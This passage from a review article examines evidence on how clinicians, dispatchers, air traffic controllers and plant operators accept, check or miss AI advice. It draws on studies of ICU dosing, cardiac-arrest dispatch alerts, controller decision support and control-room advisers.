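People did best in the two studies where they had usually or always reached their own answer before seeing the advice. The kind of error probably mattered too. An extreme dose looks wrong to anyone who knows the drug, while a low risk percentage looks the same whether it is right or wrong. Festor and colleagues acknowledge that their choice of errors may have made the stopping rate too high. Morey, Rayo and Woods write that years of experience do not reliably predict who will recover from an AI's mistakes, so the students' inexperience may not be to blame. Because the studies differ in all these respects at once, they can't show how much each difference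 contributed.

### What explanations changed

In the nursing study, adding explanatory annotations to a prediction made no significant difference, even when the annotated data did not support the prediction and might have helped people notice it was wrong. Rayo told Ohio State University that the red bar showing the prediction overwhelmed any effect the annotations had. Annotations shown without a prediction influenced people for better and worse, but less strongly than predictions did.

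*Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) examined where the physicians in the intensive-care simulator looked. The screen showed four explanations beside each of the AI's recommendations, including the patient data that had most influenced the recommendation and the AI's prediction of how the new dose would change the patient's risk of death. The eye-tracking data were usable for 19 of the 38 physicians.

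The physicians looked at the AI's screen more often when the advice was unsafe, with an average of 962 fixations (moments when the gaze rests on one spot) compared with 704 when it was safe. Almost all of the extra fixations were on the recommendation. The explanations received an average of 94 fixations with unsafe advice and 75 with safe advice, a difference that could easily be chance, though the sample was too small to rule out a real increase. The physicians also did not spend significantly more time going back to the chart or the monitor, so there is little sign in their eye movements that they were investigating why the advice was wrong. They may have recognised that the dose was dangerous without needing to investigate.

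The physicians rated the explanations 3.2 out of 4 for usefulness, but how useful they found a type of explanation had no relation to how much they looked at it. What physicians said they wanted also shaped the trauma display. Mastrianni and colleagues began their design with a survey, in which 15 of 19 physicians wanted to see the patient information used by the model and only 3 wanted details of its performance.

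### Correct alerts that made little difference

In these experiments the main danger was that people would follow wrong advice, but a trial in Copenhagen's emergency dispatch centre revealed the opposite problem. When someone's heart stops, every minute without chest compressions lowers the chance of survival, so the dispatcher has to recognise the arrest from the caller's words and tell the caller how to start compressions. *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) tested software that listened to calls and recalculated the probability of cardiac arrest every second. If the probability passed a threshold, the software could show a prominent alert on the dispatcher's main screen.

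Over 16 months, the software processed 169,049 calls. When it suspected a cardiac arrest, the dispatcher was randomly assigned to see the alert or not. The researchers then used a national registry to confirm which patients had had an arrest, and analysed 654 of these calls.

| Outcome | Alert shown | Alert hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed cardiac arrests | 318 | 336 |
| Dispatcher recognised the arrest | 296 (93.1%) | 304 (90.5%) |
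| Average time to recognition | 1.7 minutes | 1.7 minutes |
| Dispatcher gave instructions for chest compressions | 206 (64.8%) | 208 (61.9%) |

None of the differences was statistically significant, even though the software identified 85.0% of cardiac arrests across all the calls it processed and dispatchers identified 77.5%. In the group that saw the alerts, the software raised the alarm an average of 20 seconds before the dispatcher recognised the arrest. A hospital or ambulance service that bought the software for its accuracy would have expected better results.

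Blomberg and colleagues conclude that dispatchers did not comply with the software's alerts. Only 17.8% of the alerts were correct, so a dispatcher who saw one could reasonably assume it was false. The article *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* notes that the tool gave no reasons for its alerts, so dispatchers had only the call itself to judge by. The trial did not test whether either factor caused dispatchers to ignore the alerts.

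The trial's design also limited how much the alerts could help. It included only arrests that the software had detected, and dispatchers who saw no alert recognised 90.5% of those. Even perfect compliance could have added only 9.5 percentage points, but the researchers had chosen their sample size to detect a difference of 10. By a rough calculation, the observed gain of 2.6 points is compatible with anything from a small loss to a gain of almost 7. The trial therefore rules out a large benefit in these calls but not a modest one, which could still matter because a patient whose arrest is missed may die.

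Blomberg and colleagues also worked out what would have happened if dispatchers had obeyed every alert in both groups. The dispatchers would have recognised 54 more arrests and sent 1,519 more ambulances as part of a full cardiac-arrest response, a 2.7% increase in emergency ambulance dispatches. That is about 28 more ambulances for each extra arrest recognised. A service that considers this acceptable could have the software send the ambulance automatically and let the dispatcher cancel it, but the trial didn't test this.

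Swedish dispatchers followed their software much more often. In *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch*, Spangler, Morelli and colleagues (2026) studied situations in which several low-priority patients were waiting and one ambulance became free. The dispatcher selected the patients on the screen and pressed a button. In about half of these situations, chosen at random, the software then marked the patient it rated most at risk. The researchers counted the choice as correct if the first ambulance went to the patient whose vital signs later proved worst, or if the patients were equally ill.

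Dispatchers were right in 68.3% of situations with the software and 62.5% without it, while random choice would have been right in 55.7%. The result is fragile because the 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 1.00 to 1.63, and Spangler and colleagues warn that rerunning the random procedure that fills in missing data can change whether the difference is statistically significant. They also stopped the trial early, for administrative reasons, with 1,245 of the planned 1,500 situations.

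Dispatchers sent the ambulance to the patient the software chose in 80.9% of situations when they could see its choice, and in 54.0% when they could not. The researchers estimated that following the software every time would have raised the share of correct choices to 72.2%. The software also showed whether its confidence was high or low. It was right more often when its confidence was high (78.5% against 67.4%), but dispatchers followed it about equally often in both cases. In the experiment by Rastogi and colleagues, a similar label helped lay people reject some wrong predictions on a student-grades task, so a label that works there may go unused in a dispatch centre.

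The Copenhagen alert was an instruction to send an ambulance and a physician-staffed vehicle. It interrupted a call and was usually false. The Swedish software gave advice that the dispatcher had just asked for, and an ambulance was going to one of the patients anyway. Dispatchers may have followed the Swedish advice more often because of these differences or because the stakes were lower. Patients in the Swedish trial typically waited about 45 minutes for an ambulance to set off, so the trial provides little evidence about decisions that must be made within seconds.

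The choice itself did become faster, with the median time from pressing the button to sending the ambulance falling from 202 seconds to 96. Spangler and colleagues had not planned this comparison, but it suggests advice can save time when it settles a question staff would otherwise discuss.

### Early warning on hospital wards

Patients on ordinary wards can deteriorate over hours before anyone calls the emergency team. Nurses often notice subtle signs first, such as a change in colour or slight confusion. An American system called CONCERN uses the observations nurses record to warn of deterioration. Sarah Rossetti of Columbia University and her colleagues tested it in a cluster-randomised trial, in which researchers randomly assign whole groups of patients, such as those on one ward, to the system or usual care. The study was published in April 2025, according to UCSF CODEX's *Q&A with Kelly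 Gleason, PhD, RN, FAAN, on the CONCERN study*.

NVIDIA, which makes AI chips, reports that the work on CONCERN involved more than 60,000 patients between 2020 and 2022. It also reports that the system lowered the risk of death by more than 35% and shortened the average hospital stay by more than half a day. Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* reports that patients monitored by CONCERN were about 25% more likely to move to intensive care. More transfers and fewer deaths are consistent with staff acting earlier on the system's warnings.

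These results are much better than those of the Copenhagen alert. One possible reason is that nurses have more time, so they can usually check on the patient before acting on a warning. Another is that the warning builds on what nurses have already noticed. The 35% figure is a relative reduction, so the absolute reduction depends on how many patients would otherwise have died. Patient outcomes also don't show how often a low risk score wrongly reassured nurses, which is the mistake that misleading predictions caused in the nursing experiment.

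### Working without the AI afterwards

Clinicians who use AI every day may get worse at working without it, as Bainbridge predicted for plant operators. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found only one study with direct evidence of this. In that study, Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced AI to help doctors spot polyps. The 19 doctors were experienced. They continued to do some colonoscopies without AI after its introduction, so the study did not involve taking it away.

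The adenoma detection rate is the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. It fell from 28.4% of 795 unassisted procedures to 22.4% of 648, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). If the AI caused the drop, three months of regular use led experienced doctors to miss about a fifth of the cases they would have found before.

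The cause is uncertain, however. The study did not assign procedures randomly, and the patients, the season or the doctors' workload may have changed between the two periods. Doctors may also have used the AI for patients in whom they expected to find something, which would leave fewer adenomas among the unassisted procedures. The Polish figures are best read alongside *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), a prospective trial from Norway with endoscopists of different levels of experience.

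Colonoscopy is less time-critical than emergency care. A doctor who is unsure can look at the same stretch of bowel again, and one missed growth rarely harms the patient that day. The task mainly tests visual attention, whereas a trauma leader also has to decide quickly on incomplete information. The study is a reason to measure how emergency staff perform when their AI is unavailable, but its 6-point drop can't be used to predict their results.

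### What vignettes, simulators and live services can show

The evidence on clinicians comes from written or recorded cases (vignettes), simulators and live services. Each suits some questions better than others.

| | Vignettes | Simulators | Live services |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice | Researchers choose it | Researchers choose it | Occurs at its natural rate |
| Deadline | A countdown, if any | Possible, but absent from the sepsis study | Real |
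| Colleagues | Usually absent | Actors with a script | Real |
| Best suited to measuring | Whether people accept or reject wrong advice | Where people look and when they ask for help | Whether staff act on advice and patients benefit |

Vignettes make it easiest to recruit professionals, because they can take part from any hospital. Mastrianni and colleagues could therefore include five hospital systems besides their own. Researchers can also give every participant the same cases. But participants can't examine the patient, order another test or ask a colleague, which are some of the main ways clinicians catch errors. A low catch rate in a vignette study may therefore understate how often clinicians catch errors in practice. It may also overstate it, because participants have only one patient to think about and know they are in an experiment.

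A simulator restores some of these options. Festor and colleagues could observe requests for senior help and the influence of the nurse, neither of which would appear in a typical online study. But their study had only 38 physicians and 76 encounters with unsafe advice, all in one simulation centre. The physicians made a single decision for each patient and had no other patients to attend to. A third of the advice they saw was unsafe, far more than a good system would give.

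Trials in live services involve real workloads and real rates of false alarms, so the Copenhagen trial could expose a problem that the software's accuracy figures did not show. Such trials need very large numbers of cases. In Copenhagen, 169,049 calls produced 654 that the researchers could analyse. Very few such trials exist for the newest systems. *Agentic AI and related systems in nursing and nursing-adjacent work*, a review that includes AI able to carry out tasks in several steps, identified 13 reports that met its criteria for such AI, and only two of them evaluated nurses working with it in live care.

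The Copenhagen software failed to detect 15% of cardiac arrests, about 167 of the 1,110 in the calls it processed. The live trial, though large, left out these missed cases because it compared only calls that the software had flagged. It therefore can't show whether dispatchers who were used to alerts began to treat the absence of an alert as reassurance. To find that out, researchers would have to compare dispatchers with and without the system, and include calls in which it gives no alert.

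## What have studies of pilots and air traffic controllers found?

Air traffic control has no equivalent of the Copenhagen trial, because controllers don't yet use AI that recommends how to keep aircraft apart. Today's tools point out possible conflicts and predict flight paths but don't suggest actions, as Carvell, Thomas and colleagues (2026) explain in *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control*. A review by Ali, Thinh and colleagues (2025), *Human-AI hybrids in safety-critical systems*, also describes the use of human-AI systems in air traffic management as limited. The evidence therefore comes mostly from simulators. Many participants have been experienced controllers, which avoids the main weakness of research with students. But researchers have mostly studied whether controllers accept reasonable advice, and much less often whether they catch bad advice.

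### Advice in the controller's own style

A conflict between two aircraft usually has several safe solutions. The controller can turn either aircraft left or right and leave a small or large gap between them. Controllers may reject a computer's solution simply because they would have chosen another. In the MUFASA project, 16 controllers received advice that was sometimes a disguised replay of their own earlier solution. They accepted these replays more often than other advice and responded to them faster.

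A later European project, MAHALO, tried to produce such advice with machine learning. Westin, Borst and colleagues report its main experiment, which involved 34 controllers in Italy and Sweden, in *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*. They analysed data from 32 controllers, with an average of 21 years' experience among those in Italy and 17 among those in Sweden.

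Each controller first solved 36 conflicts by hand. Four to six weeks later, they supervised a software agent that did the routine work, detected a conflict between two aircraft and proposed a new heading for one of them. Controllers could accept the heading, adjust it or choose a different manoeuvre, and those in Sweden could also reject it outright. Each controller faced two conflicts nine times each, once for every combination of three kinds of advice and three amounts of explanation.

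- **Kind of advice:** matched to the controller's own earlier solutions, matched to those of the group, or optimised without regard to anyone's preferences.
- **Amount of explanation:** a line showing the proposed heading, the line with a diagram of safe and unsafe headings, or both with a text that stated how far apart the aircraft would pass.

The kind of advice mattered, but its effect differed between the two countries. One measure was how much controllers changed the gap that the advice would have left between the aircraft. These are the averages for one of the two conflicts, in nautical miles:

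| | Personal advice | Group advice | Optimised advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 1.62 | 1.52 | 0.54 |
| Sweden | 0.70 | 1.45 | 2.02 |

In the first conflict, Italian controllers changed the optimised advice least and Swedish controllers changed it most, although the differences between Swedish controllers and each other group were uncertain. Swedish controllers also changed it most in the second conflict, where the difference was clear.

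The likely reason is that the two "optimised" systems gave different advice. The Italian version aimed for a gap of about 7 nautical miles and the Swedish version for more than 10, compared with the usual minimum of 5. Westin and colleagues therefore divided the controllers at each site by how close their own usual gap was to the optimised one. Those whose usual gap was closer generally responded better to the advice. In one comparison, their median change to the gap was zero, compared with 2.57 nautical miles for the others.

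The groups had only seven or nine people each, and the researchers appear to have made 84 comparisons. Eleven were statistically significant, compared with the four or so that chance alone would produce, and one of the eleven was in the opposite direction. The preference is probably real, but no single comparison is strong evidence of it.

The experiment was also a weak test of personal advice. The machine-learning system couldn't learn reliably from so few solutions per person, so the researchers created the personal advice from patterns in each controller's earlier choices. Even those patterns were unstable, because most controllers varied which aircraft they turned, in which direction and by how much when they met the same conflict again. Westin and colleagues conclude that personalisation makes AI advice more acceptable. Given the reversal between Italy and Sweden, it seems safer to say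 that controllers prefer advice with a margin close to their own.

Accepting advice is good for safety only when the advice is good. The experiment never gave controllers deliberately wrong advice, so its results can't be used to calculate how often they would catch it. If controllers accept familiar-looking solutions more readily, they might also find it harder to catch a wrong heading that looks like their own work. Researchers could test this in the same simulator by planting a few errors.

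### Explanations that take too long

Westin and colleagues expected controllers to respond better to advice that came with more explanation. The amount of explanation had no significant effect overall, and the slight trend in the data was in the opposite direction. They suggest that the fuller displays revealed the gap the system was aiming for, so controllers who preferred a different gap could see the mismatch and correct it. If so, the explanation helped controllers judge the advice, even though it would count as a failure in a study that measured success by acceptance.

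Experts in another project raised a more practical objection about speed. Hurter, Degas and colleagues tested three displays with 21 people in *Examining Decision-Making in Air Traffic Control*. The paper's sample description lists 11 experts, mostly instructors, and 10 students about to start work, but its abstract reverses the two numbers. The advice came from a genetic algorithm, a search method that repeatedly alters and recombines candidate solutions and keeps mostly the best.

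Participants watched 45 seconds of traffic, studied one of the displays for 30 to 60 seconds and then drew the solution they would use. The plainest display showed only the recommended routes and instructions. A second added a heat map of safe and dangerous areas, and a third was a storyboard showing the solution step by step and the latest moment to act.

All 11 experts preferred the plain display, mainly because they could decide faster with it. Six of the 10 students also preferred it, while three preferred the heat map and one the storyboard. In recordings of brain activity, experts seemed to react more favourably to the storyboard than they said, but this difference was not statistically significant.

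The 30-second minimum was longer than the average of 26 seconds that Aveneau and colleagues measured between a conflict alert and the loss of separation en route. Advice on solving a conflict should normally arrive well before that alert, but a display that takes half a minute to read is useful only for conflicts that the system detects early.

Most participants saw little use for advice on conflicts between two aircraft, the only kind MAHALO tested. They thought it could help with conflicts among three or more aircraft, or when they were very busy. But controllers have the least time to study a heat map in those situations. Hurter and colleagues suggest using detailed explanations in training and planning, so that controllers can learn how the system works before they need it under time pressure.

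Experts and students also reacted differently to a solution that wasn't their own. Experts tended to assume that their own was better, and one feared being unable to recover quickly if someone else's solution went wrong. Students considered the AI's proposal equal to their own, and some began to doubt their own. This suggests that experts may rely too little on the AI and students too much, similar to the effect of experience on the pathologists who estimated tumour cells. But Hurter and colleagues mostly used ratings and interviews. Even their results on work performance are participants' opinions of whether the tool would make them faster or more accurate.

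### The German digital controller

The German Aerospace Center (DLR) has tested a digital controller, DIRC, that directly instructs some of the aircraft in a sector while a human controller handles the rest. According to DLR's *AI opens up new possibilities for air traffic control and the cockpit* (2026), the two together managed up to 25% more traffic in simulations than the current maximum for the sector. DLR's *AI-Driven Automation and Flexibility for Air Traffic Control* adds that European controllers took part and that they handled this traffic safely and efficiently.

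Neither announcement includes the number of controllers, the method used to measure safety or any mention of a test in which the digital controller failed. Slides by the project's scientific lead, Bruder (2024), list a validation study with controllers planned for autumn 2025, which may be the source of the 25% figure. Until DLR publishes these details, practitioners can treat its claim as a sign that the concept works in good conditions, but not as evidence of what happens when the digital controller fails.

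A failure of the digital controller at such traffic levels could be serious. European sectors usually have two controllers, and DLR wants the digital controller to make it possible to run a sector with one. *Design and positioning of an HMI for cooperative working*, by Böhm, Meier and colleagues, reports that in earlier simulations one controller with software support tools but no digital controller handled up to 80% of a sector's limit. If the limit were 40 flights an hour, that would be 32 flights, compared with up to 50 for the mixed team. If the digital controller stopped at the busiest moment, the human controller would face over 50% more flights than the earlier simulations covered, including many that the digital controller had been handling. Neighbouring sectors could hold back some of the traffic, but not the aircraft already in the sector.

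DLR has published more about the earlier concept of one controller with support tools. In *The Impact of Single Controller Operation Versus Dual-Operator Setups on Workload*, Hunger and Materne (2025) report no significant difference in controllers' workload ratings between working alone with the tools and working in a team of two. When traffic rose by 10%, rated workload rose by 14% in the team and by 10% for the single controller. They see single-controller operation as a promising answer to staff shortages. But the lack of a significant difference doesn't establish that the workloads were equal, and workload ratings don't show what controllers overlooked.

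Böhm and colleagues came closer to measuring that when they tested two screen designs for communicating with the digital controller. Four controllers and six other air traffic experts looked at a still image of traffic until a tone sounded. They then handled a request from the digital controller on a second display and looked back at the image, where something had changed. They noticed the change 67% of the time with one design and 63% with the other, and took about 14 seconds to find it.

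Participants noticed 88% to 100% of the changes after dealing with a conflict, but only 44% to 63% after an emergency. Böhm and colleagues attribute the difference to the kind of change they made to each image, so it doesn't show that emergencies are more distracting. The test used ten people and still images, so it can't show how often controllers would notice changes in real traffic. It suggests, though, that a controller who turns to help the digital partner may miss something else. Fourteen seconds is also more than half of the 26-second average warning.

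The division of work could make such interruptions harder to deal with. In the version that Böhm and colleagues tested, the digital controller handled all aircraft above about 36,500 feet and called on the human for situations it couldn't solve. Participants didn't expect it to cope with complex situations and preferred to take over those aircraft themselves. The human would therefore receive the most difficult cases at short notice, as Bainbridge warned. A quick handover requires both partners to have compatible pictures of the traffic. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) reviewed the past decade's research in *Toward shared situational awareness in human-AI hybrid intelligence*. They conclude that people and AI establish a shared picture by aligning their understanding, and that this picture then changes as the two diverge, negotiate and repair the differences. Repairing differences during a handover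 would use up some of the time available.

### Assistants in the cockpit

The European project HAIKU has developed AI prototypes for pilots and for controllers at remote airport towers. *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* (2025) describes three of them, whose users have very different amounts of time to act.

One prototype helps a pilot flying alone recover from startle, a disruption of thinking that can follow a sudden event and usually lasts about 20 seconds. The AI directs the pilot's attention to the instruments that matter. This could save time, but the advice arrives when the pilot is least able to judge it, and no second pilot is there to notice a mistake. A test that used only correct advice would show the benefit but would not reveal the risk. To measure the risk, researchers would have to direct some pilots to the wrong instrument and time how long they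 took to look elsewhere.

Another prototype helps a crew choose a new destination when bad weather or a closure rules out the planned one. Its recommendations account for fuel, distance, runway length and passengers' connections, and the crew can discuss the options with it. The crew often has minutes to decide, which is enough to check the fuel and the runway, but perhaps not every factor behind the recommendation.

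The third prototype carries out repetitive tasks for a tower controller, who can veto some of its actions. This resembles level 6 on the automation scale used by O'Neill and colleagues. A controller who is watching a different runway can let the veto period run out without noticing.

The developers can test these prototypes in simulators with licensed pilots and controllers, but the main result in *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* is a list of 165 design requirements, which range from the design of the system to the readiness of the organisation that will use it. Applying the list to the three prototypes suggested that it suits designs at different stages and that design teams find it acceptable. Such a list can help a team notice that pilots need a way to detect the AI's errors, but it can't show how often pilots will detect them.

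DLR has also tested cockpit assistants. In July 2025, DLR (2025) reported on a display that divides tasks between pilots and automation, and said initial results showed it could provide valuable support. That November, DLR (2025) described a simulator study of workload, situation awareness and decision-making with AIR-DA, an assistant that helps pilots follow air traffic control instructions. DLR investigated what information pilots need to assess recommendations from a third system, IPAS, which helps crews choose alternative routes and airports when time is short. The results also need to include what pilots do when the assistant is wrong, because a pilot can feel less burdened and better informed while following a wrong recommendation.

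### Grading the AI as a trainee

Carvell and colleagues work at the University of Exeter, the Alan Turing Institute and NATS, which provides air traffic control in the UK. They argue that researchers often test AI on simplified traffic problems that have little in common with a controller's job. They propose instead putting AI agents through the practical assessment that NATS gives new trainees after a five-month basic course.

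An agent can practise on about 30 simulated exercises. It then controls traffic in three unseen 30-minute exercises while an instructor watches and writes a report on each. The instructor scores each competency on four levels, from "not achieved" to "fully achieved". A separate assessor then uses the three reports together to decide whether each competency is satisfactory. The trainee or agent must pass every competency.

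The researchers assessed two agents. Hawk follows rules derived from interviews with experts, while Falcon searches for the most efficient set of safe routes. After the first assessment, the developers revised Hawk and tested it again.

| Competency | Falcon, January 2025 | Hawk, January 2025 | Hawk, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory |
| Controlling | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory |
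| Planning | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory |
| Coordination with other sectors | Satisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory |

Both agents failed on safety even though the assessors' comments record no loss of separation. NATS teaches trainees to *ensure* separation, which means giving instructions that would remain safe if the controller gave no more. For example, a trainee might stop one aircraft's climb 1,000 feet below another that is crossing its path. Letting it climb further might also work if both aircraft fly exactly as predicted, but a change in the wind or a slow response from a pilot could bring them too close. The assessor found that Hawk gave one unsafe instruction and failed to ensure separation six times, none of which would have counted in a computer score based only on losses of separation.

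Human grading is less precise than a count, so Carvell and colleagues checked whether instructors agreed. At least seven instructors independently scored each of 19 runs, some by trainees and some by agents. Kendall's W, which ranges from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings), was 0.64. That is reasonable but far from perfect agreement, and the instructors were about as consistent for agents as for trainees.

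The framework is a considerable improvement as a test of the AI, but it does not measure the controller who would work with it. Carvell and colleagues currently leave out the trainee course's assessments of communication and "human factors", which in this course means qualities such as a trainee's attitude and resilience after mistakes. They plan to adapt the human factors assessment for machines, but the resulting grade would still describe the AI, not the controller.

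If a future agent passed the whole assessment, a practitioner would know that it meets the standard of a person finishing the first stage of training, but not whether a controller would notice its remaining mistakes. The failures that the assessors found would probably be hard to notice, because nothing on the radar looks wrong until the wind changes or a pilot is slow. Controllers could catch a smaller share of a better agent's mistakes if they watched it less closely. Hawk and Falcon aren't learned systems, so their grades don't yet cover the kind of AI whose mistakes are hardest to predict, although assessors could grade a learned system in the same way.

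In *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control*, Procter, De Ath and colleagues (2026) begin to study how controllers respond to AI agents. Controllers watched Hawk and Falcon control simulated traffic and said aloud what they thought. A display marked the aircraft relevant to each agent's decision and showed Falcon's plans for them. This helped controllers diagnose some of the agents' mistakes. In one case, Hawk treated an aircraft as a threat because it was catching up with another, but the controllers judged the 12-knot difference in speed too small to matter.

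Controllers found Hawk easier to understand than Falcon, whose complete plans gave them a lot to interpret. Their trust fell when an agent repeated a mistake. One said, "you build up a sort of increasing amount of negativity towards it." Even when controllers understood an agent and considered it safe, they could distrust it because it did not control traffic the way a good controller would.

Procter and colleagues call these findings preliminary and don't report how many controllers took part or what share of the agents' mistakes the controllers noticed. The controllers also had no task other than watching the agent. In the complacency experiments by Parasuraman and colleagues, people caught automation failures very efficiently when monitoring was their only task, but much less well when they had other work. A controller who was also managing a dozen aircraft might not have noticed the 12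 knots.

### The FAA's traffic-management tool

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) is about to put AI into its national air traffic system. In September 2026, it announced SMART, an $875 million tool that Air Space Intelligence will supply. KUNR's *Do AI and air traffic control mix?* reports that the software combines over 200 sources of data, such as weather, congestion and runway closures, to recommend routes and schedules. A trial will start at three major airports in the Washington, D.C., area.

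The users will be traffic managers, who plan the flow of flights across the airspace, while controllers continue to keep individual aircraft apart. Traffic managers usually work tens of minutes or hours ahead, so they have much more time than a controller with a conflict on the screen, and may well be able to question a recommendation or ask a colleague. But if they accept a poor recommendation that sends too many flights through one sector, the controller there has to deal with those flights in minutes.

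The company's chief executive, Phillip Buckendorf, told the broadcaster NPR that the system does the computation and traffic managers choose whether to follow its recommendations: "They make the decision, they are the decider, they are the judge." That establishes who has the authority, but not how much a recommendation influences the decision or whether the manager can recognise a bad one. Swedish ambulance dispatchers also had the final say, but they were much more likely to pick the patient the software chose when they could see its choice. In that trial the influence was probably beneficial because the software was somewhat better than the dispatchers, but the same influence would do harm with worse software.

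A traffic manager also can't check 200 sources of data by hand. This is Bainbridge's problem of supervising a computer that takes more into account than a person can. Managers can still judge whether the result looks reasonable, especially if they know the local airspace, but some wrong results will also look reasonable.

Don Beyer, whose congressional district includes one of the Washington airports, said the FAA should not use his constituents as "guinea pigs for an unproven AI air traffic control system". Buckendorf responded to such fears by inviting critics to look at the technology and stressing that a machine never makes the decision. His company also supplies similar flight-planning software to Alaska Airlines and other carriers. That experience is relevant, but airline dispatchers plan for their own company, not the whole airspace.

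Dave Riley, a former FAA controller, called the tool a step in the right direction but doubted that passengers would notice much difference. He considers the shortage of controllers a bigger problem. Riley mostly questions the tool's benefits, while Beyer objects on safety grounds, and a successful demonstration of the software would not fully answer Beyer. KUNR's report mentions no study of how traffic managers perform when the tool gives poor advice, which is the evidence that would support the claim that people remain in charge.

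### What controllers report from work

Controllers have worked with older automation long enough to describe its effects. In allAfrica, Cindy Hendrikse, a researcher in aviation law and former air traffic services officer in Johannesburg, summarises her doctoral survey of controllers from South Africa, the US, Canada, Europe, the UK, New Zealand and the United Arab Emirates. The survey pointed to complacency, over-reliance and fading manual skills, and to increased workload when automation failed.

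These answers agree with the laboratory research, but they can't show how common or serious the problems are. Hendrikse's article gives no sample size, and controllers with bad experiences may have been more likely to answer. People can't report errors they never noticed, and most will be reluctant to admit some that they did notice. The survey also can't separate AI from ordinary automation.

Hendrikse began her research after a rise in South African aviation incidents. In 2021–2022, accidents in general aviation (flying outside the airlines and the military) rose by 69% from the previous year, and incidents by 77%. These figures are weak evidence against automation, because people flew less during the pandemic the year before and many things other than air traffic control cause accidents in small aircraft.

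Self-reports are more useful for finding out how people actually use a system. Most of the controllers Hendrikse surveyed said their automated systems did not work well together and that they used unofficial workarounds. She says some of these workarounds led to incidents, including reduced separation between aircraft. A simulator study could easily miss this problem, because participants usually have one new tool, a short briefing and instructions to use it as intended. Controllers in her survey also said their training had not fully prepared them for using the automation in practice.

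Respondents said they did not trust AI to do their work, yet none of them knew how their workplaces already used it. Distrust can't lead controllers to check an AI system's output if they don't know it comes from AI.

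## What have studies in control rooms, military units and security centres found?

An experiment at a US government laboratory used a realistic replica of a control room and a working neural network as the AI adviser, but it had only one participant. Studies of chemical plants and drones have tested more people, most of them students, technology workers or university staff. The reviews discussed earlier don't count operator studies separately for control rooms, military units and security centres, so they can't show how many there are of each.

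### Nuclear and chemical plants

When something goes wrong in a nuclear plant, the crew has to decide which written procedure applies. If they start the wrong one, they lose time on steps unrelated to the fault. *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024) summarises a test of software that helps with this choice. The participants were 32 graduate students with backgrounds similar to those of new operators. With the software, they made 25% fewer errors, took 25% less time and were 18% more accurate. The summary describes no case in which the software picked the wrong procedure.

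Jamieson and Skraaning tested licensed nuclear crews, but their computerised procedures worked throughout while a valve failed. That leaves the same question open.

Other nuclear papers propose systems without testing them with operators. *AutoGraph* (2025) proposes a network of linked facts that would connect procedure steps to on-screen controls so that software could carry out the steps. Abbas and colleagues describe a framework for the first response to a nuclear emergency that cut the number of tasks by 95% in scenario tests. This might reduce the crew's workload, but it might also make the crew lose track of what the plant is doing, and researchers can't tell these effects apart by counting tasks. Abbas and colleagues acknowledge that the framework relies on fixed rules and still needs rigorous verification.

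Researchers have also studied whether AI can catch operators' mistakes. In *The role of AI in detecting and mitigating human errors*, a 2024 review from the University of Tennessee and Idaho National Laboratory, Gursel, Madadi and colleagues conclude that it can help. They cite an estimate that human error contributes to 70% to 90% of accidents in complex systems such as aircraft, ships and nuclear plants. People often use such figures to argue for adding AI, but the figures leave out accidents that operators prevented. An AI system that removes some human errors and adds some of its own could make a plant safer or more dangerous.

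Abbas and colleagues ran an experiment on a simulated formaldehyde plant. Forty-seven people dealt with faults, some with an AI adviser and some without. The adviser reduced perceived workload and increased situation awareness in the scenarios tested.

Part of this adviser is an influence diagram, a model of causes and effects that draws on expert knowledge and the physics of the plant. It estimates the probability of each possible fault and recommends the action with the highest expected utility:

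$$EU(a) = \sum_j U(a, h_j)\, P(h_j \mid e)$$

Here $a$ is an action, $h_j$ is a possible fault, $e$ is the evidence from the plant's instruments, and $U$ is how good the action would be if that fault were the real one. Suppose the evidence makes a stuck valve 70% likely and a broken sensor 30% likely. Operating the valve by hand scores 10 if the valve is stuck and −5 if the sensor is broken, so its expected utility is 7 − 1.5 = 5.5. Switching to a backup sensor scores 2 if the valve is stuck and 8 if the sensor is broken, so its expected utility is 1.4 + 2.4 = 3.8. The system recommends operating the valve because that has the higher expected utility. A second program, trained by trial and error, helps supply the specific settings.

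The formula also shows how the adviser could mislead an operator. Suppose the real cause is a leak that the experts left out of the diagram. Unless the diagram has a category for unknown faults, the probabilities of the listed faults still add up to 100%, so the system still recommends an action with exact settings. An experiment would have to include a fault like this to test whether operators would notice.

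*Managing the unexpected* (2025) describes a larger experiment on a simulated formaldehyde plant, with four groups of 23 people. Most were master's students in chemical engineering, and the average age was 25. The first group had no alarm rationalisation (removing or ranking alarms so that fewer compete for attention). The fourth had the most support, including an AI adviser, so that the researchers could measure what AI added to improved alarms and on-screen procedures. This is a good design because a plant that introduced better screens and an AI adviser on the same day could easily credit the AI with an improvement that came from the screens. The 47 people in the study by Abbas and colleagues may be among these 92, so adding the two totals could count them twice.

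Experiments with many people are easier to run when the simulator is cheap. In 2012, the NRC sponsored a project to obtain a low-cost simulator for studying how people perform in current and new control rooms.

### One operator and an electricity grid

Electricity operators spend much of their time preparing for failures. In contingency analysis, they work out what would go wrong if the grid lost any single piece of equipment. *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations* (Wenskovitch, Jefferson and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which losing one line would cause voltages to fall to 80% of normal, and the operator has 15 minutes to protect the grid against that loss. They first look for nearby equipment that can raise the voltage, then for a generator to start, and cut off some customers only if those steps aren't enough.

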